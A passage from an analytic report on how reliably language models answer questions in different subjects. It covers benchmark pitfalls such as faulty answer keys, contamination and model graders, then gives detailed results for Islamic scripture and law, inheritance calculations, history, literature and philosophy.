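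*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tests whether the same questions stay difficult after translation. It applies item response theory to 103 fairly small models on translated MMLU questions, in seven languages and six subject groups. On a scale where 1 means the order of difficulty is the same in every language, science and medicine averaged 0.647 and the other subjects 0.564. Outside the sciences, difficulty estimates from one language may therefore be a poorer guide to difficulty in another, which is one reason to separate the effects of subject and language.

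The method can't show on its own that models are weaker in history than in science. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change its predictions. Separate estimates for science and history therefore have no common zero. The same low history scores could come from weak models or hard questions.

Dhar and colleagues faced a similar problem when comparing languages. They solved it with anchor questions, whose difficulty ranking changed least across translations. This method doesn't carry over to subjects, because a history question is not a translation of a physics question. People who took tests in both subjects, as students do on the ENEM, can link the two instead, but the gap is then relative to those people. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) also found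 that, in simulations, the estimates were less reliable when abilities did not follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution.

When no group of people has taken both tests, researchers can still compare models with each other. This comparison can show that o3-mini is unusually weak in history for a model so good at science, but it can't show that models in general are worse at the humanities.

### Wrong answer keys

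In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The paper estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error, such as a wrong official answer, two correct options or unclear wording, but the rate varies greatly by subject.

| Subject | Faulty questions per 100 |
|---|---|
| Virology | 57 |
| Logical fallacies | 26 |
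| College chemistry | 25 |
| Professional law | 18 |
| High school European history | 9 |
| World religions | 1 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| College physics | 0 |

These errors can create a gap between subjects or hide one. When Gema and colleagues counted only the questions without errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in college chemistry rose from 59% to 73%. They found no errors in the philosophy questions, so comparing the original scores in the two subjects would have made the model look 14 points worse at chemistry than it was.

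Outside professional law, faulty questions are similarly common in MMLU's STEM and humanities subjects, at about 4% when each subject is weighted by its number of questions. Including professional law raises the humanities rate to about 8.5%, because it accounts for more than two thirds of the faulty humanities questions. Many of the law questions had more than one correct answer, and they are based on American law, which is not always specified.

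To measure the gap fairly, researchers need to check the questions in both subjects to the same standard and drop or repair the faulty ones. Checking only one subject can make the comparison less fair. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 30 to 40 points after correction on questions where Zhai and colleagues found an error in the question or the official answer. The team did not repair the humanities questions, so comparing the corrected science scores with the humanities scores would shift the gap in favour of science, whether or not the models were better at it.

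### Questions that models have seen before

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training text, can also raise scores more in one subject than in another. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and counted a question as contaminated if the results contained much of its wording and the correct answer. They found contamination in 18.1% of the STEM questions and 10.3% of the humanities questions, which suggests that it may raise scores more in science than in the humanities.

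The samples are small, though, and the difference of 7.9 points is within its margin of error of 8.0. The rates for single subjects are even less precise because each is based on only nine questions. Philosophy had the highest rate, at 67%, or six questions out of nine. A question can also be online without being in a model's training text.

Reddy and Karmakar also reworded 100 questions, replacing key names with clues, and tested six models on both versions. Average accuracy fell by 19.8 points in both law and ethics, by 5.1 in mathematics and by 2.1 in history. They interpret this as a sign that models had memorised the original wording. But a clue also adds a step to the question, and there were only about 17 questions per subject. The web search and the rewording produced conflicting results on whether science or the humanities benefits more, so it would be a mistake to use either set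 of figures to adjust a published gap.

Contamination certainly occurs. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for searching training text, found 27.7% of MMLU's questions and 16.2% of MMLU-Pro's in one widely used collection. *SuperGPQA* reports that several leading models often gave the same wrong answers as exercise websites, with the same faulty working. The best protection is to write new questions in both subjects and keep them private until the test. When a model's training text is public, researchers can search it for each question and leave out any they find.

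### Grading written answers

Many developers use a language model to grade written answers. This works well when there is one short answer to look for. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the final answer in a mathematical solution and compare it with the answer key, and the model's grades were nearly identical to those of human graders.

Automatic graders seem less dependable when the grade is a matter of judgement. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people graded the same answers to questions about culture. For general quality, the correlation between models and people was 88% as high as the correlation among the people. For two more subjective criteria, it was 58% and 66% as high. Because the answers and the graders stayed the same, the difference must come from the criteria.

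Law exams show a similar pattern. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a study of Thai bar exam essays, found that model graders easily agreed on the parts of the marking scheme with a fixed answer but disagreed on the parts that needed interpretation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded models' answers to a Polish legal exam and always gave higher marks than the human committee. It missed many legal weaknesses that the committee noticed, and gave the best exam 90 points and a much worse one 85.

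Newer graders may do better. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions about literature, linguistics and logic. In one question, models must explain what "Drop the lore man" means as a reply to someone with a long story to tell. The phrase could mean "tell me the story" or "leave it out", and full marks require both meanings. Human experts and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the models almost identically, but they graded separate sets of answers, so they might still give the same answer different marks.

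A reliable ranking of models isn't enough to measure the gap between subjects. If an automatic grader gives every literature essay ten points too many, the models stay in the same order, but every comparison between literature and mathematics is off by ten points.

A grader's agreement with humans also depends on which humans a developer checks it against. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's grades for 1,600 news summaries with those of two groups of people. The average correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers, although the crowdworkers largely agreed with each other. The study covered news summaries, not humanities essays, but it is a good reason to have specialists in each subject grade a sample of the answers the model grades, and to report the model's agreement with them by subject. Questions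 with several valid answers also need a marking scheme that accepts all of them.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

Neither MMLU nor *SuperGPQA* was built to compare subjects, and a published gap from either should be read as a rough estimate. A study designed for the purpose could follow these steps:

1. List the topics that count as each subject, and decide in advance how large a gap would matter.
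2. Write new questions in both subjects, in the same language and with the same number of options. Don't remove questions because a model got them right.
3. Label each question as mainly recall, calculation or interpretation, and compare like with like.
4. Use enough questions. At around 60% accuracy, a margin of 4 points takes about 1,150 in each subject.
5. Ask specialists to check every answer key before any model takes the test, and to grade a sample of any written answers without knowing which model wrote them.
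6. Give both sets of questions to the same group of people and to several models.
7. Publish the raw gap, the gap corrected for guessing, the margin of error and the gap for the human group, along with the result for every question.

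## How reliably do models answer questions about religion?

The strongest models answer multiple-choice questions about the Quran almost perfectly, but they make far more mistakes when they have to write out exact rules of Islamic law. Most of the detailed evidence on accuracy comes from tests about Islam, so we can't generalize from it to religion as a whole. These tests also contain no science questions, so they can't show whether models do better in science.

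### Recall of the Quran

The Quran has 6,236 verses in 114 chapters, called surahs. Abdelaal and colleagues wrote 2,013 questions about its text. For some, a model has to give the number of verses in a surah or identify the surah a verse comes from. For slightly more than half, it gets a surah and a verse number and has to pick the text of that verse. The wrong options include a very similar verse from elsewhere and a verse two places away, and sometimes the right answer is that no such verse exists.

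The *IslamicMMLU* benchmark also has 4,000 questions on hadith, which are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said, did or approved, and 4,000 on fiqh. The fiqh score leaves out 800 questions that test which school of law a model prefers. The researchers tested 26 models in early 2026 and averaged each model's three subject scores to get its overall score.

| Model | Quran | Hadith | Fiqh | Overall |
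|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.3% | 93.0% | 89.1% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.0% | 88.2% | 83.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.6% | 90.8% | 72.7% | 86.0% |
| Fanar-Sadiq | 94.4% | 72.9% | 77.4% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 60.1% | 71.1% | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Jais-2-70B | 48.1% | 77.8% | 64.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 32.4% | 41.6% | 45.2% | 39.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall score, and GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model, had the lowest. The Quran was the strongest subject for all eight of the highest-ranked models but the weakest for 14 of the 15 lowest-ranked.

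Even within the Quran, a model's accuracy can vary widely from one kind of fact to another. DeepSeek v3.2 gave the right number of verses for 113 of the 114 surahs, but it matched verse numbers to their text only 41.5% of the time. The first task requires one number for each surah, while the second requires the positions of thousands of verses. A user who tested the model with a few questions about the length of surahs would greatly overestimate its reliability.

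A model with a near-perfect score at picking the correct verse from four might still misquote a verse in a written answer. The questions also did not test whether a model can explain what a verse means.

### Hadith and the problem of authenticity

Abdelaal and colleagues took their hadith questions from the six collections that Sunni Muslims consider most reliable. They set four tasks of about 1,000 questions each. The table shows how three of the models did.

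| Task | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 | Jais-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the collection a hadith comes from | 96.4% | 87.6% | 78.8% |
| Fill in a missing word | 95.8% | 95.2% | 78.7% |
| Name the chapter of the collection | 96.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Grade the authenticity of a hadith | 82.9% | 76.1% | 66.9% |

In Abdelaal and colleagues' own scores, naming the chapter was the best or joint best task for 22 of the 26 models, which contradicts their claim that it was the hardest of the four tasks. Grading authenticity was the worst task for every model except GPT-4, which did worse at naming the collection.

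Hadith are a main source of Islamic law, and scholars grade each one as authentic, good, weak or fabricated. A model that presents a weak hadith as authentic could lead someone to follow a ruling with little support.

The low scores don't show that models are bad at judging evidence. A hadith normally comes with a chain of narrators, the people who passed it on, and its authority depends on that chain. The researchers removed the chains so that the names would not reveal which collection a hadith came from. A model therefore had to remember the grade rather than work it out. The researchers also used lines of Arabic poetry as their fabricated hadith, so some questions tested whether a model could tell a hadith from a poem.

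### Models built for Arabic

Abdelaal and colleagues tested five models built for Arabic on Arabic questions about Islam. Only Fanar-Sadiq, which looks up Islamic sources before it answers, came near the leading general models. The other four scored between 54.0% and 66.0% overall.

Jais-2-70B was one of those four. *Jais 2* (2026), its developers' own report, describes training on more than 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Arabic and strong results on religion, mainly in comparison with other open models. Yet two general-purpose open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, scored higher on *IslamicMMLU*, at 68.5% and 66.7%. Jais-2-70B beat both on hadith but trailed both on fiqh and, by a wider margin, on the Quran, where it got fewer than half the questions right.

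### Islamic law with answer options

Fiqh was the weakest of the three subjects for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5. Some fiqh questions ask for the position of a named school, such as the Maliki view on learning sorcery. Others require combining several rules, comparing schools, or determining whether part of a ritual is essential or only recommended.

Abdelaal and colleagues found that models often gave the ruling of the wrong school even when the question named the school it was asking about. Every model had difficulty comparing schools, and the best score on those questions was 76.7%. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was largest on questions that combined several facts, where the scores were 87.2% and 41.1%.

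All the fiqh questions come from one encyclopedia, and OpenAI's models extracted its rulings and wrote the questions. This could have favoured OpenAI's models, although Google's Gemini 3 models came first. A professor of comparative jurisprudence at Al-Azhar University in Cairo checked 213 questions and approved 207, so errors in the answer key probably explain only a small part of the models' mistakes.

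### Islamic law without answer options

Scores were much lower when models had to write their own answers. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 questions in English. The questions came from 38 legal texts written over about 1,200 years, chosen with a preference for texts that are less common online. The texts belong to the four main Sunni schools, two Shia schools and the small Zahiri school.

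GPT-5 came first with 67.65% of its answers correct, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came last with 30.96%. The prompts for these scores included a few worked examples, but leaving them out changed no model's score by more than 4.2 points.

The researchers also report that 21.25% of all GPT-5's answers were hallucinations, which they defined as answers that were wrong, or partly right but containing something invented. This rate is not comparable with the hallucination rates from *AA-Omniscience*, because those leave out the questions a model got right.

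OpenAI's o3 graded the answers against a reference answer. Two experts in Islamic law also graded 140 of the harder ones without seeing each other's marks or o3's. Agreement between them was good, at 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Why lists were harder than explanations

Elmahjub and colleagues sorted their 13 tasks into three levels of difficulty for a human scholar. The models' results did not follow those levels.

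| Task | Difficulty for people | Questions | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a named book covers a topic | Low | 267 | 93.6% | 90.6% |
| Say whether the author cites another jurist, and who | Low | 83 | 47.0% | 34.9% |
| List the conditions for a contract or ruling | Moderate | 34 | 47.1% | 38.2% |
| State the effect of an article in a legal code | Moderate | 57 | 57.9% | 56.1% |
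| Explain the reason behind a ruling | High | 63 | 77.8% | 74.6% |
| Connect a ruling to a general legal maxim | High | 17 | 70.6% | 76.5% |

All nine models did worse at listing conditions than at explaining the reason behind a ruling, with or without worked examples. For GPT-5 the difference was 31 points, with a margin of error of about 20, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Two answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to questions from the same Hanafi law book show the contrast. The first question was about the conditions of a salam contract, in which a buyer pays in full now for goods delivered later. Claude gave some of the six conditions in the answer key but added two that are not in it: that the goods must be available, and that the contract must name the place of delivery. The second question was why the Hanafi school forbids selling one debt for another. Claude correctly explained that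 the rule prevents usury and excessive uncertainty, and said when an exception applies.

Elmahjub and colleagues argue that a model can explain a ruling from general principles that apply throughout Islamic law, such as the rule against usury. A model can't work out a particular book's list of conditions from general principles, so it has to remember the list. If it doesn't, it tends to give conditions that sound right. The prompts named the book, author and page but did not include the text, so the models had to answer from memory.

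Grading probably contributes too. An answer counted as fully correct only if it contained every core element of the reference answer. A model with an independent 90% chance of remembering each of six conditions will remember all six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). An explanation with one or two core elements gives the model fewer chances to leave one out. The reference answer also follows one book, so a condition that other jurists accept could still count as invented.

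No model got more than 47% right on one of the tasks the researchers rated easiest, which was to say whether an author mentions another jurist's opinion and, if so, whose. The researchers describe the problem as a "mid-complexity failure zone", but the need to recall a particular text exactly better explains both this result and the poor lists.

### Why the two benchmarks give such different results

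The best scores on each benchmark differ by 26 points. GPT-5's scores show that much of this difference is unrelated to how well models know Islamic law. The last row recalculates GPT-5's score on the written-answer test using the number of questions in each task.

| Comparison | Multiple-choice test | Written-answer test | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on each test | 93.8% | 67.65% | 26.1 |
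| GPT-5 on both | 89.9% | 67.65% | 22.3 |
| GPT-5, law questions only | 83.5% | 67.65% | 15.9 |
| GPT-5, law questions only, all questions counted equally | 83.5% | 77.0% | 6.5 |

The choice of models accounts for about 4 points, because Elmahjub and colleagues did not test Gemini 3 Flash. Removing the Quran and hadith questions, which have no equivalent in the other test, eliminates another 6 points.

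The largest part of the difference between the two tests comes from how Elmahjub and colleagues calculate the overall score. They average the scores on the 13 tasks, so a task with 5 questions counts as much as one with 267. If every question counts equally, GPT-5 scores 77.0% (553 of 718). The same calculation leaves differences of 7 to 12 points between the tests for the other three models included in both, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

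However, counting every question equally isn't clearly fairer, because it gives a lot of weight to the 267 questions about whether a book covers a topic. Even the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, got 97.75% of these right, so they may not require much knowledge of the law. Without them, GPT-5's score falls back to 67.2%.

The remaining difference probably comes partly from the format. Correcting GPT-5's multiple-choice score for guessing reduces it from 83.5% to 78.0%, and that correction doesn't account for the help a model gets from seeing the right ruling among the options. The subjects differ too. About a third of the multiple-choice law questions concern prayer, while Elmahjub and colleagues concentrated on contracts, property, family and criminal law and left out books that deal only with ritual. Their use of less common texts and additional schools may also have made their test harder.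 The published scores are not enough to separate these effects.

### Differences between schools of law

A model can also be more reliable for followers of one school than another. In the study by Atif and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged 46% fully correct answers in English and 28% in Arabic, but its English results differed greatly between schools. Each row covers 120 questions in each language.

| School | Correct in English | Wrong in English | Correct in Arabic | Wrong in Arabic |
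|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | 56% | 10% | 30% | 22% |
| Hanbali | 49% | 15% | 28% | 20% |
| Shafi'i | 41% | 18% | 29% | 12% |
| Maliki | 37% | 23% | 26% | 21% |

A follower of the Maliki school asking in English was more than twice as likely to get a wrong answer as a follower of the Hanafi school. Atif and colleagues suggest that the web contains more Hanafi material. They describe Gemini 2.0 Flash as even across the schools, but their figures show a similar pattern, with the model answering 50% of questions correctly for Hanafi law and 34% for Maliki law.

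The Hanafi advantage almost disappears in Arabic. On the Arabic multiple-choice questions in *IslamicMMLU*, GPT-4o scored lower on Hanafi law (75.9%) than on any of the other three schools, including Hanbali law (83.7%). If uneven training text causes the Hanafi advantage, the unevenness may be mainly in English.

The answer key is another possible cause. Atif and colleagues knew the Hanafi school best and corrected mistakes they noticed in several entries, so the Hanafi answers may be more accurate than the others. But they used the same rulings in both languages, so a better key should have helped in Arabic as well. GPT-4o drafted the questions and reference answers and graded the results. People checked the drafts and a sample of the grades, but the process could still have favoured GPT-4o over its competitors.

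### False premises and admitting ignorance

Questions about religious law sometimes contain a mistake, which a reliable model should correct. Elmahjub and colleagues included 51 questions with a false premise. In one, they asked how a "major Maliki work" organises legal principles, although the book is Hanafi.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted only 4 of the 51 false premises, and GPT-5 accepted 9. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted 44. According to the paper's summary, six of the nine models accepted more than 40%, but in its detailed results, five did with worked examples in the prompt and four did without them. One of the five, Llama 4 Maverick, accepted 21 of 51, or about 41%.

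Models that accepted more false premises had lower overall scores, with a correlation of −0.87. This is partly because the overall score includes the false-premise questions.

The models hardly ever said that they did not know. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained most often, at an average of 3.66% across the tasks. It abstained mainly on questions about which jurist an author cites, declining to answer about a quarter of them. Caution was sensible there, since its accuracy on those questions was only 35%.

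Developers and users can ask models to be more cautious, but the effect is hard to predict. Atif and colleagues tried a prompt that warned repeatedly about the harm of a wrong answer. In Arabic, GPT-4o abstained on 38% of questions but still got 30% wrong. Fanar, an Arabic and English model, abstained on 84% of questions in Arabic but only 4% in English, where 54% of its answers were wrong. With a milder warning, it abstained on 25% of questions in English. Each figure comes from only 48 answers, so small differences mean little, but the gap between Fanar's two languages is far too large to be chance.

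### Inheritance law

Models that can reason through several steps do well on Islamic inheritance law. The Quran and the legal tradition assign fixed fractions of an estate to certain relatives. If a man leaves a wife, two daughters, a full brother and 12,000 dirhams, the wife receives an eighth (1,500 dirhams), the daughters share two thirds (8,000), and the brother takes the remaining 2,500.

Sometimes the fractions add up to more than the whole estate. If a man leaves a father (1/6), a mother (1/6), a wife (1/8) and four daughters (2/3), the total is

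4/24 + 4/24 + 3/24 + 16/24 = 27/24.

A rule called *awl* then reduces every share in proportion by changing the denominator to 27, so the wife receives 3/27, or one ninth. A model has to identify the heirs, exclude relatives blocked by closer ones, assign the fractions and make any adjustment, and one early mistake makes the final shares wrong.

*QIAS 2025* (Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which research teams were given 1,000 multiple-choice questions on Islamic inheritance, each with six options. The best system got 97.2% right using Qwen3-4B, a small model that the team had trained on inheritance texts and questions. The paper also cites an earlier test in which o3 scored 93.4% and Gemini 2.5 scored 90.6%, while Jais, Mistral and Llama models stayed below 50%. One team found that asking for structured, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's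 accuracy from 67% to 81%. The best score on a separate set of questions about general Islamic knowledge was 93.7%.

The next edition, *QIAS 2026* (Bouchekif, Eltanbouly and colleagues, 2026), removed the answer options and asked for a complete solution to each of 500 cases. It gave credit for each stage of a solution, so the scores are not the share of cases solved. The best of the 16 teams scored 0.935 out of 1 with a system that looked up similar cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.901 without such help. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a newer model, scored 0.84, but a different team tested it with its own prompt, so this doesn't show that it is worse at inheritance law. The cases come from a larger collection, on which *MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026) tested six models. One commercial model scored about 90%, and all the open models scored below 50%.

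These results suggest that a religious subject with clear rules and one right answer is not necessarily hard for a model. But the competition covered only the majority opinion among jurists, and 456 of the 500 test cases needed no adjustment. Only five involved *radd*, the rule for sharing out a surplus. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles unusual families or disputed cases.

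A language model may not be the best tool for calculating inheritance shares. The researchers generated the correct shares with an ordinary online calculator. The second-place team used a language model only to identify the heirs in the text, and a conventional program to apply the law and do the arithmetic. It scored 0.931, almost the same as the winner.

### Invented and misquoted scripture

In their review of earlier work on inheritance questions, Bouchekif and colleagues report that several models, including Llama and the Arabic model ALLaM, often supported wrong rulings with verses or hadiths that do not exist. These invented quotations can make a wrong ruling more persuasive to a reader who trusts them.

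According to Abdelaal and colleagues, IslamicEval 2025 was the first shared competition on this problem, and 13 teams took part. Its dataset contains false Islamic content from several language models. The teams had to detect these errors, so their results do not show how often chatbots make them.

Multiple-choice scores don't measure how often models invent verses either, because the model only picks a letter. To test this directly, researchers could ask models for rulings with supporting quotations and check every quotation against the Quran and the hadith collections. They would report separate rates for invented, inaccurate and misattributed quotations, and for correct rulings.

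### Other religions

There is little evidence of this kind for the Bible, Jewish law, or Hindu and Buddhist texts. The evidence for Islam is also incomplete, because *IslamicMMLU* covers only Sunni sources and most of the legal texts in *IslamicLegalBench* are Sunni. General exams offer little help. MMLU includes a world religions subject, but a good score on it can't show whether a model can correctly answer questions about a particular dispute in the Talmud.

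There is also no good reason to assume that scores for Islam would carry over to other religions. The Quran has a standard Arabic text with numbered verses, so a researcher can check a quotation word for word. Most readers of the Bible use one of many translations, and an accurate quotation from one can look like a mistake when checked against another. Catholic and Protestant Bibles also differ in which books they contain. Hindu and Buddhist traditions have many varied scriptures in several languages, and a model could answer questions about a famous text such as the Bhagavad Gita well but questions about the rest badly.

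Some tests cover Christian or general religious content, but they don't measure accuracy. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* records whether an answer mentions religion at all, so an answer could satisfy it and still misquote the Bible. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) tested 14 models on 120 situations in which an English-speaking Christian might ask for guidance. These include core beliefs, questions on which Christian traditions disagree, and personal crises where referring someone to another person matters more than giving a complete theological answer. Structured instructions improved every model's score, by an average of 3.96 points. A model could do well on this test by handling disagreement carefully and referring people to a pastor when necessary, even if its knowledge of scripture were poor.

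## How reliably do models answer questions in history, literature, philosophy and linguistics?

The strongest models now do very well on school-leaving history exams, and in 2026 one reached gold-medal level on new linguistics olympiad puzzles. They are much less reliable when a specialist expects every relevant detail, and older models did badly on obscure historical facts. Models have also invented references, but the best figures on that are from 2023. Of these tests, only the study of invented references compares its subject with science.

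### Obscure facts about past societies

Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, tested seven models, all now old, on about 36,000 multiple-choice questions about some 600 societies, mostly from before the Industrial Revolution. The questions came from the Seshat Global History Databank, which researchers have been building with historians and archaeologists since 2011.

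Each question names a society, a period and a feature, such as writing. The model has to classify the feature as present, absent, "inferred present" or "inferred absent". The inferred categories apply when there is little direct evidence but indirect evidence indicates that the feature was present or absent, so the correct answer depends on how good the evidence is as well as what it suggests.

GPT-4-Turbo scored highest, at 46.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B scored lowest, at 33.6%. Random guessing would score 25%. These scores are balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy across questions grouped by which of the four answers is correct. Ordinary accuracy makes the models look better because "present" is the correct answer 47% of the time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page gives GPT-4-Turbo an ordinary accuracy of about 53%, about six points higher than answering "present" to every question.

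The models had trouble even when they didn't have to tell direct evidence from indirect. When the only options were "present" and "absent", GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.2%, where guessing gives 50%. After correction for guessing, GPT-4o scored about 26% both on this version and on the one that separated direct from indirect evidence.

GPT-4-Turbo scored highest on questions about Latin America (49.2%) and lowest on those about Oceania (38.0%). It scored 44.4% for Europe and 42.6% for Sub-Saharan Africa, so it was not consistently better on Western regions. By period, it scored 55.3% for 8000 to 6000 BCE but 38.7% for the years after 1500 CE.

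Models' higher accuracy on early history is surprising, because people have written far more about recent centuries. Hauser and colleagues suggest that the complexity of later societies makes questions about them harder for models. Questions about early societies may also be easier to answer by elimination. A model can infer that a Stone Age village had no professional judges without any information about that village.

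Hauser and colleagues conclude that the models fell short of expert knowledge, but they did not test any historians on the same questions, and a specialist in ancient Rome might also do badly on questions about early Polynesia. Experts had reviewed only 14,000 of the 36,000 data points, although the researchers expected further review to change fewer than 5%.

### A school-leaving history exam

Newer models do far better on history that schools teach. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Polish school-leaving history exams from 2023 to 2025. In most questions, students work with sources such as texts, maps and photographs, and each exam ends with an essay. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while the average student scored 44.1%. The exams and official answers were already online, so some of them may have been in the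 models' training data.

Almost all the models scored higher on world history than on Polish history. The gap was negligible for the two top-scoring models but ranged from 2.3 to 10.8 points for the other six. Grok 4, for example, scored 97.6% on world history and 91.7% on Polish history.

Some of the remaining errors came from misreading what a source was. One question asked which of three documents was the oldest. Grok 4 and both Gemini models answered correctly on all three attempts, and GPT-5.4 did so once. The other four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised the documents but never answered correctly.

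On a similar question, six of the eight models ordered the sources by the dates of the events they described instead of the dates they were written. That method would place a book written in 1900 about the Crusades before a newspaper from 1800, even though the newspaper is the older source.

### Questions at the level of historical research

Models score much lower when historians write the questions and list everything a good answer should contain. In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 400 questions about the imperial examinations, which China used for over 1,300 years to select officials. Some questions require defining a term, such as *gongshi*, a kind of examination graduate. Others require facts, a reasoned discussion or an essay in the style of a historical candidate.

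The historians wrote an average of 27 marking criteria per question. A model earns points for each criterion it meets and loses points for serious errors. Excluding the candidate essays, the highest score was 28.1 out of 100, by Qwen3-235B. Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.7, GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 14.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13.0.

Gemini 3 Pro met only 26% of the criteria for presenting facts, but it rarely lost points for serious errors. Its low score therefore seems to come mostly from what it left out, and the best models' scores don't mean that about three quarters of what they wrote was false. A student who wanted a short definition might find the same answer perfectly good.

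Models were weakest at bringing together conflicting views, where most met between 2% and 12% of the criteria. They were strongest at classical writing, where nearly all met more than 85%. They could therefore imitate a strict literary form much better than they could supply the facts a historian wanted.

Gao and colleagues also tested about 20 history professors and doctoral students, with and without reference books. The best models were competitive on reasoning and on the candidate essays. On terms and facts, they were far behind the historians who could use books. That comparison favours the historians, because the models had to answer from memory.

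The benchmark itself has weaknesses. DeepSeek-R1 did the grading, but it also took the test and came second on the non-essay questions. Its marks correlated with historians' marks at 0.77. One sample question also dates the 46th year of the Qianlong emperor's reign to 1749 instead of 1781.

*Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compared five history benchmarks. Scores fell sharply when the tests moved from multiple-choice to written answers, from Western to global history, and from questions models might have seen to ones they had not. Hutchinson concludes that historical reasoning is still beyond the leading models.

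The Polish results don't fit that conclusion well, because many of the questions needed written answers and the best models still scored above 96%. Requiring written answers is therefore not enough on its own to make models fail. How obscure the facts are and how much detail is required probably matter more.

### Working from historical documents

The historian Benjamin Breen tested several models and judged them favourably in *The leading AI models are now good historians* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that Breen had supplied the original sources, so the models did not have to answer from memory. Breen's good results are therefore compatible with the poor scores on the Seshat questions.

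Models can invent text even when they have the source document. *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive* describes tests of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on Chinese newspaper clippings from the 1940s. When the models lost track of an article, they invented passages that were historically plausible but did not appear in it. A historian who did not check the clipping could quote these passages as part of the article.

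Some archival questions also require a model to read manuscripts, translate and search. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* presents 414 such questions in 29 ancient and modern languages. GPT-4o got 18.6% right with web search and 28.5% with specialised tools for tasks such as reading scans and searching archives. Newer models may do much better.

### Literature and philosophy

Some questions about literature are factual, such as who wrote a line or which earlier text it quotes. Others are interpretive, such as why the author used the quotation. Finding allusions falls between the two, because a critic has to judge whether a similarity is deliberate.

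*'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (Cameron, 2026) describes a system for finding biblical allusions in Cormac McCarthy's 12 novels. Software matched rare words in the novels with the King James Bible, and language models judged whether the matching passages were really connected. Cameron also gave a model the novels without the Bible text and had it flag passages that sounded biblical. This method can catch a line such as "the last and the first suffer equally", which echoes the Gospel of Mark but contains no rare words.

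The system found 62 of 115 allusions that scholars had already documented, or 54%. It found 75% of the direct quotations but only 30% of the cases where McCarthy had transformed a biblical image. Cameron attributes the overall limit mainly to the word-matching software, so the 54% does not directly measure how well the models judge literature.

The system also reported 234 allusions that Cameron had not found in published criticism. Some may be discoveries and others coincidences. To tell them apart, literary scholars would have to judge a sample without knowing which allusions came from the system.

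Models scored slightly higher in philosophy than in science on *SuperGPQA*, but multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model can build a good argument. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports that models such as GPT-3 could write text comparable to that of professional philosophers, including Daniel Dennett. Experts could tell the difference more often than chance, but less often than expected. This doesn't show that GPT-3 could state Dennett's views correctly or defend them well, and the model is now very old.

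The Polish history essays provide more recent evidence of how well models argue. Some topics required an essay against a given claim, but GPT-5.4 failed to argue against it in two thirds of its attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, took the expected side 78% of the time.

Essays on the wrong side received almost the same marks as those on the right side, averaging 14.68 and 14.69 out of 15 respectively. Trzoss and colleagues conclude that the marking scheme rewards fluent writing over historical thinking. A near-perfect essay mark is therefore weak evidence that a model can make the argument a question asks for.

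### Invented references

One study seems to show that models invent more references in the humanities. In the summer of 2023, Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write introductions to academic papers and to include a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, with every reference. They then checked all 102 references (*Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References*, 2024).

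| Result | Natural sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|
| The cited work exists | 72.7% | 76.6% |
| The DOI exists | 70.9% | 38.3% |
| The DOI is the correct one for the work | 32.7% | 8.5% |

GPT-3.5 was much worse at giving DOIs in the humanities than in the sciences, but it was no more likely to invent the works it cited. The DOI figures alone therefore give a misleading picture of the difference.

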